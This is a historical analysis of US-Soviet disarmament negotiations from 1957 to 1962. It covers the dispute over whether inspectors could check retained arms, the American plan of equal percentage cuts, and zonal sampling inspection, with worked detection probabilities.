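By 1957 the two sides were discussing a limited first agreement. Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, written for Zorin that year, explained why the United States wanted to reduce forces to only 2.5 million men at first. Stassen wrote that any disarmament commitment needed adequate inspection, and that the Soviet Union did not want comprehensive inspection at the outset. A smaller cut would fit the inspection that Moscow might accept. If states made that cut and the partial inspection worked, the United States would consider going down to 2.1 million. After that, with wider inspection, it hoped to negotiate further reductions, but not below 1.7 million.

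Cheating matters more as cuts go deeper, for troops as well as missiles. If a state hid 200,000 soldiers, its advantage would be 8 per cent at a limit of 2.5 million, about 12 per cent at 1.7 million and 20 per cent at 1 million. Inspectors can therefore miss more at the beginning without putting the other side in serious danger. The inspected state also reveals less at the beginning, when it does not yet know whether its rival will make the deeper cuts. The Americans later developed this early form of matching inspection to the size of the cut into inspection by zones.

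Stassen applied similar thinking to weapons. The Soviet delegation had proposed a first cut of 15 per cent in armaments, but he replied that nobody could check a percentage without knowing the total. A state with 10,000 tanks might declare 8,000, scrap 1,200 and claim a 15 per cent cut, when the real figure was 12 per cent. Instead, he suggested that each state list specific quantities of named weapons built since the Second World War and deliver them to depots under international supervision. The inspectors would only have to confirm that the weapons had arrived. They would not learn how many similar weapons the state had kept, so this method suited a small cut better than a deep one.

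The memorandum set different orders for different nuclear measures:

- States would stop all tests for ten months as soon as the agreement took effect, while they installed a system to detect tests. The control board could then extend the halt or limit the size of later tests. Stassen conceded that waiting for the inspection system before stopping had disadvantages.
- States would stop making nuclear material for weapons only after inspectors were in place. He proposed 1 March 1959 for installing the system and a halt about a month later. Inspectors would watch the plants and the material made from then on, without having to reconstruct past production.
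- States with nuclear weapons would then move agreed quantities of material to peaceful uses. If the two powers had 200 kilograms to transfer between them, the Soviet Union could give up 94 and the United States 106. They would not need to know the size of each other's stocks.

The test halt was to start before inspection, but it would last only ten months, so a state that suspected cheating would not have to wait long to resume testing. The Americans insisted on having inspectors in place before any halt in making bomb material, because that halt was meant to last.

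The two sides still had to agree on what partial inspection would cover. Moscow had proposed an aerial inspection zone around Alaska and the Soviet Far East that took in 77 per cent of the United States but only 32 per cent of the Soviet Union. Stassen complained that the Soviet part was relatively undeveloped and held fewer forces, while the American part contained test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases. He wanted zones of similar area and importance on both sides.

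Political conditions had become less of an obstacle to the first cut in troops. According to the United Nations record of the Subcommittee, the British representative, Noble, told the House of Commons on 3 July that the members generally agreed not to attach such conditions to that cut. But Stassen promised only to negotiate the deeper cuts, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection without knowing whether American forces would ever fall below 2.5 million. His eventual floor of 1.7 million was also higher than the 1 to 1.5 million that the Western governments had proposed in 1955, and Moscow was still asking for that lower range.

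## The 1961 agreed principles and the sentence that was left out

In 1957 the Western governments offered a small cut under partial inspection. Two years later the Soviet government argued that the dispute over inspection would disappear if states disarmed completely and quickly. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, but only after removing a sentence about inspecting the arms that states kept.

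### The Soviet complaint of 1959

The Soviet government set out its case in a declaration on 18 September 1959, the day Khrushchev spoke to the General Assembly (reprinted in Potyarkin and Kortunov). It called control one of the main obstacles on which earlier talks had failed. It said it had always supported strict inspection of disarmament measures once governments had agreed on them, but it objected to inspectors gathering intelligence on a state's weapons while nobody was disarming. It argued that governments that made control a precondition for cuts were blocking any settlement and would not accept such inspection themselves.

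The Soviet government's strongest argument concerned the nuclear industry. Power stations and bombs use the same material, as the American consultants had noted in 1946, so inspectors would need access to a very large number of plants to be sure that nobody was diverting it. The Soviet government compared this to "a sort of foreign trusteeship" over much of a country's economy, which no state would accept while it distrusted its rivals.

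The Soviet government wanted to escape this circle of distrust by disarming within four years, in three stages:

1. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would cut their forces to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each, with armaments to match.
2. All states would disband their remaining forces and give up their bases abroad.
3. They would destroy their nuclear weapons, missiles, military aircraft and chemical and bacteriological stocks, and abolish war ministries and general staffs.

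This order put nuclear weapons last, whereas Gromyko's convention of 1946 had put them first. An international body would supervise the programme, with powers matched to the measures under way at each stage. Once disarmament was complete, its inspectors would have free access to everything subject to control and could photograph any country from the air. No state could suspend the programme or attach conditions that the agreement did not contain.

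The promise of free access only partly answered the Western objection. The Soviet government said that states would by then "have nothing to hide from each other", but this would be true only if all of them had obeyed, which inspectors were supposed to check. If a state had kept twenty bombs, inspectors might have found them, but by then the other states would have disbanded their armies and destroyed their own bombs. The Soviet government proposed to take violations to the Security Council or the General Assembly, but neither could have called on anything stronger than police.

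### Drafting the principles

McCloy and Zorin began their talks in Washington on 19 June 1961. The State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions* contains the short draft that McCloy offered that day. Under the draft, states would verify compliance throughout and would enter a new stage only after a decision that they had carried out and verified everything in the previous one. McCloy also wanted negotiators to be free to agree on early measures without waiting for the whole programme.

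Zorin feared that these early measures would replace disarmament. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, he said on 30 June that the United States seemed to want isolated measures involving "control over armaments". He said that if the United States accepted the Soviet programme, Moscow would accept any controls the Americans asked for. He also asked why the United States, if it could accept time limits for individual measures, could not add them up to set a limit for the whole programme.

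The Soviet delegation produced its own draft principles in late July. The American negotiators warned in the State Department's *Telegram 305 from Moscow* that this weakened their argument that Moscow was blocking negotiations by refusing to discuss principles. On 2 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent them a revised draft, much of which survived into the final text. In *Telegram 428 to USUN*, he told them to make no unnecessary concessions. He thought Moscow was in a weak propaganda position, and that during the Berlin crisis and after the new Soviet nuclear tests an agreement on principles would be "a sham rather than reality". As late as 16 September, in *Telegram 566 to USUN*, officials in Washington assumed that the talks would fail.

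Two days later the American mission in New York reported that Zorin had accepted the whole American statement except for one sentence.

### Stages, balance and access

*Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) contains the eight agreed paragraphs. Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, sent it to the General Assembly on 20 September with a covering letter they both signed. Paragraphs 4, 5 and 6 deal with the order of disarmament and inspection.

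Paragraph 4 divided disarmament into stages and required a time limit for each stage and each measure. States would move to the next stage after a review and "a decision that all such measures have been implemented and verified". Any extra inspection arrangements for the next stage also had to be ready when appropriate. Both governments compromised. The Soviet government had wanted a programme that nobody could interrupt in 1959, but now accepted a checkpoint between stages. The Americans accepted time limits, though not the single limit for the whole programme that Zorin had requested.

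The negotiators did not specify who would make the decision, or what would happen if a stage's time ran out first. They also dropped the word "agreed" from Rusk's draft, which had required the inspection arrangements for the next stage to be agreed as well as ready. Under his wording, governments could have started disarming before they had settled how to inspect the later stages, and any of them could then have held up the next stage by withholding agreement.

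Paragraph 5 required balance, so that at no stage "could any State or group of States gain military advantage". The two governments did not define an advantage, and each could accuse the other of seeking one. Zorin did so on 15 November in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961). He complained that the first stage of the latest American plan would reduce both powers' delivery vehicles while the United States kept its foreign bases. He claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in delivery vehicles and had no bases abroad, so the cuts would weaken its main defence. He gave no figures for the Soviet lead, and the claim about bases depended on how he defined them. On 14 September, according to the State Department, McCloy had asked him how Moscow would classify bases "in a taken-over area".

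Paragraph 6 seemed to settle the inspection dispute in the Americans' favour. International control would apply to all measures from beginning to end and give "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations". All parties would belong to an International Disarmament Organization, an inspection body within the United Nations framework, which would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places". This veto was over entry to a site, not the veto over punishing violators that Baruch had tried to abolish.

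But the inspectors would have this access only "as necessary for the purpose of effective verification", and the extent of control would depend on the disarmament measures that states carried out at each stage. To verify that a state had destroyed 30 missiles, inspectors might need access only to the place where it destroyed them, but to verify that it had reduced its total to 70, they might need to look anywhere a missile could be. The Soviet government had tied control to the current measures in much the same way in 1959, and so had Rusk in his draft of 2 September. Both governments could therefore sign paragraph 6 without changing their positions.

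### Control over disarmament and control over armaments

The sentence that Zorin rejected, at the end of paragraph 6, would have removed this ambiguity. It would have required inspectors to confirm both that states had made the agreed cuts and that their retained arms did not exceed the agreed levels. When the two governments published the principles without it, McCloy wrote to Zorin to put the American position on record. In the speech of 15 November, Zorin quoted McCloy's description of the demand as "a key element in the United States position".

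Zorin had replied to McCloy by letter the same day, 20 September. In November he told the committee that control had to be over disarmament and "not over the armed forces and weapons retained" at any stage. *Control over disarmament* meant that inspectors would check the weapons a state was giving up. The Americans also wanted *control over armaments*, which would let inspectors check the weapons it was keeping.

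Zorin argued that inspection of retained arms would do nothing to enforce disarmament and would give "a unilateral advantage to States with aggressive intentions". He did not explain the advantage, but he probably meant that inspectors who counted a state's remaining missiles would also learn where they were, which would help an attacker target them. He called control without the destruction of weapons "a legalized espionage system".

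The Americans could answer that a limit on retained arms is itself an obligation. If a treaty allows a state 70 missiles and nobody may count them, the other parties have no firm assurance that the state is honouring the limit. The Americans could also appeal to paragraph 5, because a state that secretly kept extra missiles would gain a military advantage at that stage over a rival that obeyed.

The dispute mattered most for partial cuts. Zorin said in November that governments could not control the production of delivery vehicles unless they also agreed to destroy them, and by then the Soviet programme required states to destroy them all in the first stage. When the lawful number is zero, no state has lawful missiles whose locations it needs to keep secret, and any missile is a violation, though inspectors would still have to find it. The Americans preferred to begin with partial reductions,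 under which states would lawfully keep missiles for years.

### What inspectors could certify

Suppose a state declares 100 missiles and agrees to destroy 30, which leaves it with a lawful 70. It destroys the 30 in front of inspectors, but it also has 50 undeclared missiles at a base it left off its list.

| Question | Control over disarmament only | Control over armaments as well |
|---|---|---|
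| Did the state destroy 30 missiles? | Yes. The inspectors watched it happen. | Yes. The inspectors watched it happen. |
| Does it have 70 left at its declared sites? | The inspectors do not count them. | Yes. The inspectors counted them. |
| Does it have missiles anywhere else? | The inspectors do not look. | The inspectors have found none so far, or they have found some of the 50. |

Under the Soviet reading, the inspectors would truthfully report that the state had made the full cut. But the state would still have 120 missiles, more than the 100 it originally claimed. It would have cut its real force by a fifth, from 150 to 120, while appearing to cut it by three-tenths. A rival that had honestly declared 100 and destroyed 30 would have 70.

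The inspectors would not see the 50 missiles. Because the state had not declared them, it would never bring them to the destruction site, and the inspectors would have no right to visit other bases. Better instruments or more staff would not help. The inspectors could not even check the original declaration of 100, because they could not count the remaining 70.

Under the American reading, inspectors would have had a chance of finding the 50 but no guarantee. A count at the declared sites would show the promised 70 missiles, and if the inspectors then searched a hundred other sites without success, they could say only that they had found nothing there. An honest state, meanwhile, would have had to reveal the positions of all 70 of its lawful missiles and admit foreigners to many bases that had none.

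### Why Washington accepted the omission

McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean advised President Kennedy to give up the sentence. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, sent on 18 September, they conceded that a statement of principles could appear to mean more than it did, but they thought a refusal would look worse. Moscow had accepted everything else, so it could accuse the Americans of looking for a pretext to avoid agreement. The United States had also said earlier that it would negotiate without any agreed principles, so it could hardly refuse now because the two sides disagreed on one point.

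They also saw a propaganda gain, since an agreement would end the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament and give the idea "a distinctly American twist". They could keep their position, because Zorin had agreed that both governments could reserve the question for later talks.

McCloy and Dean proposed four ways to protect the American position:

- The delegation would file with the United Nations a memorandum that it had already given the Soviet side, stating the American demand in the strongest terms.
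- McCloy would write to Zorin to restate the demand and affirm that Washington had not modified it.
- The forthcoming American disarmament plan would include the demand in its preamble.
- American speakers would repeat it in the General Assembly debate.

These steps kept anyone from claiming that the United States had conceded the point, but they did not oblige Moscow to do anything. McCloy and Dean noted that the Soviet side had accepted much useful American language, but they defended the agreement mainly by its effect on opinion. They did not claim that Moscow had moved closer to accepting inspection of retained arms. They wanted officials to tell the press that the statement was "a fairly limited step" that only cleared an obstacle to new negotiations.

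Rusk agreed. On the evening of 19 September he told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that the government could live with the text but that it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan". In October, Rusk's State Department said in *Telegram 913 to USUN* that it preferred not to follow Britain's suggestion of joining Moscow in a resolution endorsing the principles, because this might create an "illusory impression" of wider agreement.

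In November Zorin proposed such a joint resolution. In the same speech he accused the Americans of reading into the principles a meaning that would make disarmament harder. He objected that the first stage of their new plan would cut each power's forces only to 2.1 million men, while inspectors would examine all remaining forces and armaments, the atomic industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons.

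He also repeated Khrushchev's 1960 offer to accept Western proposals on control if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament programme. The offer is hard to reconcile with his refusal to let inspectors check retained arms, which was the main Western proposal on control. Either Moscow did not mean the offer to cover those inspections, or it might have accepted them in return for much larger cuts. By Zorin's account, the Western governments replied only that both sides should design the controls together, so they never found out which.

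## The American draft of April 1962: equal percentage cuts

On 18 April 1962 the American delegation in Geneva presented its *Outline of Basic Provisions* for a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Under this plan the two powers would cut every major type of weapon by the same percentage each year. The Outline also required inspectors to confirm that each state's retained arms did not exceed the agreed levels, a demand McCloy had left out of the joint principles the previous September.

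President Kennedy called the Outline the most comprehensive and specific set of proposals that any country had made on disarmament. But the foreword to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), which reprints his statement, notes that the Outline was not a draft treaty. The Americans left many working details, including the location of depots and the rules of verification, to annexes that the parties would have to negotiate. Stevenson sent the full text to the United Nations that November, with two amendments from August (*Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, 1962).

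### The first three years

Stage I would last three years and consist of three one-year steps. The procedure would be the same in each step, after an initial declaration:

1. Each state subject to the cuts tells the International Disarmament Organization how many weapons of each type it had on an agreed date.
2. In the first part of the year it delivers a tenth of that original number to depots that the Organization supervises.
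3. In the second part of the year it destroys those weapons or, where appropriate, converts them to peaceful uses, and inspectors verify this.
4. The Organization also provides assurance that the weapons outside the depots do not exceed the agreed level. One method the Americans suggested was to open each country to inspectors zone by zone.

After three years each state would have given up 30 per cent of its original inventory. The depots would have let inspectors count the weapons being scrapped without visiting the bases they came from. The depots would also have let each government check, before destroying its own weapons, whether its rival had delivered its tenth. But the Outline did not give a state the right to take its weapons back if its rival had delivered too few.

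The cuts would have covered ten categories, from heavy bombers and long-range missiles down to tanks, armoured cars, large artillery and warships of 400 tons or more. Within each category, states would have declared every type separately. In the heaviest category, for example, the United States would have listed the B-52 bomber, the Atlas and Titan missiles, the Polaris submarine missile and the bomber-carried Hound Dog missile. Cutting by type would have stopped a state from meeting its quota by scrapping only its oldest equipment. With 500 modern bombers and 500 old ones, a state making a 30 percent cut would have had to scrap 150 of each, not 300 old ones.

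Equal percentages also spared the negotiators the nearly impossible task of deciding how many tanks equal one bomber, a question that would not arise if each side gave up 30 per cent of both. But a percentage means little unless the total is correct, as Stassen had told Zorin in 1957. The American method therefore depended on the declarations and on the inspection of retained arms that Zorin had refused in 1961.

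### New weapons for old

The April text let states keep making weapons during Stage I, within agreed allowances, if they destroyed an extra weapon for each new one. A state with 1,000 missiles in a category would have had to destroy 100 in the first year, leaving 900. If it built 20 more that year, it would have had to destroy 120 to reach the same total.

The new weapon only had to be in the same category as the old one, not of the same type, so a state could have replaced ageing missiles with better ones. To limit this, the Americans proposed that for larger aircraft and for missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more, states would have to cut total "destructive capability" as well as numbers by 10 per cent a year. But the Outline did not define "destructive capability", and a new missile can be more accurate or harder to attack without being more destructive. The rule did not apply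 to tanks, small aircraft or ships.

The Soviet representative attacked these provisions on 1 August. He said that new missiles, aircraft and submarines would keep coming off the production lines while states met their 30 per cent quota with worn-out ones, so that "under the guise of disarmament" they would renew their armaments. Five days later Dean quoted the charge back to the committee, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting* (1962), and proposed new rules:

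- States could not test or produce new types of weapon during Stage I.
- They could build a weapon only to replace one of the same type. A new B-52 would require the destruction of another B-52, beyond those already due for scrapping, or proof that an accident had destroyed one. A Minuteman missile could not replace a B-52.
- They could not expand or modernise their weapons factories or build stand-by plants, which a government might use if it meant to abandon the treaty.

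Dean said that his clarification proved the Soviet charge "completely and totally incorrect", but it is fairer to say that it met the charge. In April the Americans had proposed to halt the development and testing of new types only in Stage II, and they had given the Minuteman as an example of a new type that a state might declare in Stage I. The amendment also removed the need to define destructive capability, since a weapon could only replace its own kind. This was a real concession to a Soviet objection, and Dean used the occasion to ask which types Moscow proposed to cut.

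### What would wait until later

The Americans scheduled other measures more slowly than the cuts in major weapons.

| | Stage I (three years) | Stage II (three years) | Stage III (length not fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major weapons | Cut by 30 per cent | Cut the remainder by half | Eliminate, except arms for internal order |
| Small arms, light mortars, transport vehicles and other minor equipment | No cut | Cut by half | Eliminate, except arms for internal order |
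| American and Soviet forces | 2.1 million each | 1.05 million each | Only forces for internal order and men for a UN force |
| Material for nuclear weapons | Stop production; transfer an agreed quantity to other uses | Cut the stock by agreed percentages | Transfer the rest |
| Nuclear warheads | No required cut | Dismantle those whose material states give up; register the rest | Eliminate |
| Military bases | No required closures | Close those on an agreed list | Close the rest, except those for internal forces |

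A state that joined late would have had to catch up. If it first reduced its arms in Stage II, it would have had to cut them by 65 per cent in that stage, because a 30 per cent cut followed by a 50 per cent cut leaves 35 per cent.

The Outline treated soldiers differently from weapons. Suppose one power had 3 million men and the other 2.5 million. A 30 per cent cut would have left them with 2.1 million and 1.75 million, but the Outline set a ceiling of 2.1 million for both. Under that ceiling, the larger army would have lost 900,000 men, at 300,000 a year, and the smaller one 400,000. A common ceiling removes a lead in numbers that equal percentage cuts would preserve. The American plan thus used two standards of balance, a common ceiling for manpower, where Western governments had long feared Soviet strength, and equal percentage cuts for weapons.

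The draft's nuclear measures began with production. Each state would have listed every plant that could make material for bombs, with its location and capacity, and stopped making that material for weapons. Inspectors would have checked the listed plants and looked for others. Each of the two powers would have moved an agreed quantity of weapons-grade uranium to other uses under inspection. States would also have stopped nuclear tests, if an earlier treaty had not already banned them, and those with nuclear weapons would have promised not to help others acquire them.

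The parties would have kept their existing warheads for three years while they studied how to reduce them. In Stage II each state would have declared all its nuclear material and cut the amount it held for weapons to a "minimum" that the Outline did not specify. In the last six months of that stage it would have registered its remaining warheads and given them serial numbers, to help inspectors confirm in Stage III that none were left. Registration would not have revealed undeclared warheads, the weakness that the American Atomic Energy Commission had identified ten years earlier.

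### A leader with 1,000 missiles and a rival with 100

Suppose one power starts with 1,000 missiles of a given type and the other with 100, and both obey the treaty exactly.

| Point in the programme | Leader | Rival | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 to 1 |
| After one year | 900 | 90 | 810 | 10 to 1 |
| After two years | 800 | 80 | 720 | 10 to 1 |
| End of Stage I | 700 | 70 | 630 | 10 to 1 |
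| End of Stage II | 350 | 35 | 315 | 10 to 1 |
| End of Stage III | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The leader could call this generous, because by the end of Stage II it would have destroyed 650 missiles and its rival only 65. Its lead would have fallen from 900 missiles to 315, and it would give up the rest in Stage III. It could also say that neither side had improved its relative position at any point, which is how Dean understood the agreed principle that no state should gain a military advantage. In November he told the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament that the most effective way to disarm was to maintain the present military balance while an inspection body was set up.

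The rival would see a tenfold disadvantage that lasted at least six years. It would also worry about how many of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, 10 of the original 100 would survive, but only 7 of 70 and 3 or 4 of 35. Ten surviving missiles might be enough to deter an attacker, whereas three might not. When the rival had 35 missiles, the leader would still have 350, enough to devastate any country and to aim ten at each of the rival's. Equal percentage cuts can therefore make the weaker side less secure during disarmament, even though the ratio does not change.

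The rival would also get most of its benefit at the end. If the programme broke down after Stage II, the leader would still have 350 missiles to the rival's 35, and inspectors would already have seen parts of the rival's territory. Under a common ceiling of 100 missiles, the leader would have had reason to complain instead, since it would have destroyed 900 missiles and the rival none. The joint principles of 1961 did not help to choose between these rules, because they forbade any state to gain an advantage during disarmament but left open whether the treaty should preserve an existing one.

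There was dispute over which power was ahead. If the Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles, as Zorin had claimed in 1961, equal percentage cuts would have protected its lead. His main grievance would then have been that the Americans left some of their assets out of the first cut, chiefly their bases abroad.

### The nuclear threat and the foreign bases

The Soviet bloc's most persistent objection was that the American plan would leave nuclear war possible for years. The Soviet draft of March 1962 (forwarded in Zorin and Dean, 1962, *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen*) would have eliminated all means of delivering nuclear weapons in its first stage. Under the American plan, 70 per cent of them would have remained after three years and 35 per cent after six. One delegate in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament complained that the first stage of the American draft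 contained no measure of nuclear disarmament. This was true of warheads, but the delegate overlooked the halt in producing bomb material and the 30 per cent cut in nuclear-delivery missiles and aircraft.

At a later meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, another critic argued that the Americans were linking a 30 per cent cut to "100 per cent control", and asked what would stop a state from making more refined nuclear weapons in the meantime. The figure for control was an exaggeration, since inspectors would have had access to only some zones during Stage I. The question about new weapons was stronger, because the Americans had by then agreed to ban new types of missile and aircraft but not new warheads. States could have gone on making warheads from their existing material until Stage II, although they could not have tested them.

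Zorin and Dean argued over the same points in New York on 16 November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1279th Meeting* (1962) summarises their speeches. Zorin said it made little sense to cut all arms in the same proportion, because nuclear weapons threatened peace far more than machine-guns or pistols did. He asked why the Western powers gave priority to a nuclear test ban but not to nuclear disarmament.

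Dean, who had spoken before him, had argued that if states destroyed all nuclear weapons and means of delivery in the first stage but only 30 per cent of their conventional arms, the United States, almost surrounded by ocean, could not answer appeals for help from other parts of the world. The Soviet Union and its allies, he said, could still move freely from East Germany to China. The Soviet definition of delivery vehicles partly supported this argument. As Dean had explained to the Geneva committee in August, the Soviet draft covered all submarines and every warship and military aircraft that could carry a nuclear weapon. The Americans would therefore have lost much of the navy and air force they needed to fight overseas, while the Soviet army would have kept most of its tanks.

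Zorin answered that ships and aircraft could still easily take troops across the Atlantic, and that the European members of NATO already had forces about equal to those of the Warsaw Pact. He said Western governments had not challenged his figures. He also pointed out that eliminating delivery vehicles would make American territory invulnerable again. That would have benefited the United States considerably, but it would not have reassured West Germany, whose eastern neighbours would have kept most of their tanks.

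The dispute about bases followed from the same geography. The Outline treated all bases alike, "wherever they might be located", and required no closures until Stage II. Dean argued that Soviet territory was so vast that Moscow did not need foreign bases, and that Greece and Turkey had asked for American help after Khrushchev boasted that he could use rockets against them. Later in the meeting, Zorin maintained that foreign bases were a threat while bases at home were defensive, and that the Soviet Union could not give up its long-range missiles while American bases remained around it.

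The cuts in weapons would not necessarily have reduced the forces at those bases, because the Outline set a percentage for each type of weapon but did not specify where the weapons had to come from. If the United States had 100 bombers of one type, 30 of them abroad, it could have met its whole Stage I quota from the 70 at home. Zorin therefore had a reasonable complaint about timing, though his distinction between threatening and defensive bases was harder to justify so soon after the Soviet Union had stationed missiles in Cuba.

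He also objected that the American commitment to abolish nuclear weapons was only a general aspiration because the treaty as a whole had no time limit. The draft did require states to eliminate every remaining warhead in Stage III. But that stage was to be completed "as promptly as possible", and the Americans had left its length to later agreement, so a state that joined in 1962 could not have known when the last warheads would be eliminated.

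## Inspection by zones: a compromise based on sampling

The Americans suggested *progressive zonal inspection* as a compromise over the inspection of retained arms. Each state would divide its territory into zones, and inspectors would count the retained arms in a few zones at first and in more as disarmament went on.

### Wiesner's argument and Sohn's plan

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that deeper disarmament requires more inspection. He contributed an essay on comprehensive systems of arms limitation to *Arms Control*, a 1960 issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*.

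Suppose a government can tolerate a rival hiding up to a tenth as many missiles as the government itself has. When each side has 1,000 missiles, inspectors need to be able to find a secret stock of more than 100, but when each side has 100, they need to be able to find one of more than 10, which takes a much closer search. States could therefore increase inspection as they made deeper cuts, as Stassen had suggested for troops in 1957.

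In 1961 Wiesner sketched a way to check a limit on missiles. Each state would report how many missiles it had made, how many it was giving up and where the rest were. Inspectors would check the production figures by visiting factories, reading their records and questioning their staff. They would also look for hidden missiles from the air and through random visits on the ground, one area at a time. Wiesner thought that sampling made complete certainty unnecessary. But his plan required each state to reveal the positions of its remaining missiles at the start, which Moscow least wanted to do.

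Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, found a way to delay that disclosure. He assumed that governments would accept inspectors at fixed posts more readily than teams that roamed the country, so he limited the roaming teams to one region at a time. The plan he published in 1962 worked as follows:

1. Each state gives the inspectors two lists. One names the facilities that they will watch constantly, and the other gives the number of weapons in the whole country and in each region, without locations.
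2. Inspectors take up posts on the borders between regions and at the main railway, road and air junctions.
3. The inspection body or the other parties choose a region at random and without warning.
4. The state then lists what is in that region and where. Its figures should not differ significantly from the totals it has already given.
5. The inspectors check the list and supervise the disarmament of that region. They repeat the procedure at each new stage.

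The rule is like having one person cut a cake and another choose the slice. A state has to commit to a total for every region before it learns which one inspectors will visit, so it risks being caught if it lies about any of them.

Sohn published two variations in September 1962. In one, the inspectors would choose a zone and seal its borders, and the state would remove every weapon there before they entered. This required no declarations. A state would have had good reason to spread its forces evenly, since any zone might be chosen first. The other variation resembled the American plan, with a 10 per cent cut in major weapons and a declared total for each zone. In 1964 Sohn and the lawyer Grenville Clark proposed ten zones, each containing about a tenth of a country's military resources. Inspectors would open one zone every six months while the country cut its forces by a tenth, so the share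 of the country open to inspection would always match the share of its forces it had given up.

### How the American scheme would have worked

Section G.3 of the Outline, as the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published it, stated the general rule that the extent of inspection should depend on the amount of disarmament under way and on how dangerous a violation would be. It then gave an example of how to apply the rule:

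1. A state divides its territory into an agreed number of zones. Every zone is open to selection from the beginning of Stage I.
2. At the start of each one-year step, the state declares the total arms, forces and specified activities in each zone. It does not reveal exact locations.
3. Other governments choose a zone. Neither the inspected state nor any state associated with it may take part in the choice.
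4. The state declares the exact locations of its forces and arms in that zone.
5. Inspectors search the zone from the air and on the ground, with free access for the measures they are checking. Other arrangements guard against undeclared movement into or out of the zone.
6. The zone stays open to further visits while inspectors move on to others. By the end of Stage III they have inspected the whole country.

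Suppose a state has cut its missiles from 1,000 to 700 and declares 70 in each of ten zones. Its rival then chooses one zone to inspect, and the state must say where the 70 missiles in that zone are. The inspectors count them and search the rest of the zone for others. If they find 90 in total, the state has broken the treaty. If they find 70, they have learned where a tenth of its missiles are, while the positions of the other 630 remain secret.

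This secrecy covered only forces and weapons. The Outline also required each state to declare the location of all its production and testing facilities, and inspectors could visit them wherever they were. The division into zones would therefore not have helped a government hide its missile factories.

The Americans left the parties to negotiate the number of zones, how many of them inspectors would open in Stage I, and the timetable. They offered the whole arrangement only as an example of a possible agreement. This left room to bargain, but Moscow could not tell how much of its territory it would have to open in return for the first 30 per cent cut.

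### The chance of finding hidden weapons

Suppose the parties agree on ten zones and open three of them during Stage I, to match the 30 per cent cut. If *N* is the number of zones, *n* the number opened and *m* the number that contain hidden weapons, the chance that inspectors open at least one zone with hidden weapons is

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are 120 ways to choose three zones out of ten. If a state hides its weapons in one zone, 84 of the choices miss it, so the chance of detection is 36 in 120, or 30 per cent. If it uses two zones, 56 choices miss both and the chance is 53 per cent. With three zones, 35 choices miss all of them and the chance is 71 per cent.

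If the inspectors open one zone a year, the chance of detection grows as follows.

| Zones with hidden weapons | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Two | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| Three | 30% | 53% | 71% |

If inspectors had opened six of the ten zones by the end of Stage II, their chances of finding weapons hidden in one, two or three zones would have been 60, 87 and 97 per cent. The probability of catching a violation therefore rises as the cuts deepen, as Wiesner's argument requires. Using more zones changes little if inspectors open the same share of them. If they open six of 20 zones, the chance of finding weapons hidden in two zones is 52 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if they open three of ten.

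These figures assume that inspectors find every hidden weapon in an open zone, that no weapons leave before they arrive, and that they choose zones at random. The first assumption is optimistic for a zone the size of several American states. If inspectors have only an even chance of finding the weapons in a zone they open, the three-year figures fall to 15, 28 and 40 per cent.

Random choice matters because a cheating state can respond to a pattern. If the inspectors open three zones out of ten, the zones' chances of being inspected average 30 per cent, so at least one zone must have a chance of 30 per cent or less. If they give three zones with well-known bases a 60 per cent chance each, the other seven average only 17 per cent, and the cheating state would hide its weapons there. Dresher (1962) treated a related problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*,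 written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The inspector in this game may examine a fixed number of items or events and has to allow for tampering with the group being sampled.

Whether a 30 per cent risk would deter a government depends on what it expects to gain from cheating and to lose if inspectors catch it. A few extra missiles might not be worth that risk, but a secret force large enough to win a war might be. Finkelstein (1962) observed in *Arms Inspection* that a cheating government would know the limits of an international inspection system and could use them to calculate its chance of escape. It could not calculate the risk from a rival's spies and other sources of information, because it would not know how good they were. Under the zonal scheme, the published odds of detection would therefore have been a minimum, which rivals' intelligence would have increased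 by an unknown amount.

### Where sampling fails

Sampling by zones is weakest against a single large cache, which could also do the most damage. If a state spreads 200 secret missiles evenly over ten zones, inspectors who search thoroughly will find some in the first zone they open. If it puts all 200 in one zone, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting through Stage I undetected. A big secret base might be easier to notice by other means, but sampling alone would give no extra protection against it.

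Mobile weapons cause a different problem. Inspectors can search the right zone and still find nothing if a train has already carried the missiles across the border, and a submarine at sea is not in any zone. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, had proposed a partial solution in 1960. States would keep missiles still in one region while inspectors counted them, and missiles elsewhere could continue to move. Separating the armed regions with areas under unlimited inspection would make it harder to shift weapons between them. Inspectors could count ships as they returned to port.

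The size of a country also matters, because small zones are easy to escape from and large ones are hard to seal. Belgium has an area of about 30,000 square kilometres, so ten equal square zones would each be about 55 kilometres across. A lorry could leave any of them in about an hour. A tenth of the Soviet Union would form a square about 1,500 kilometres across, and inspectors would have about 6,000 kilometres of border to watch. The Outline applied the zonal scheme only to parties for which it was "applicable", which left room for other arrangements in small countries.

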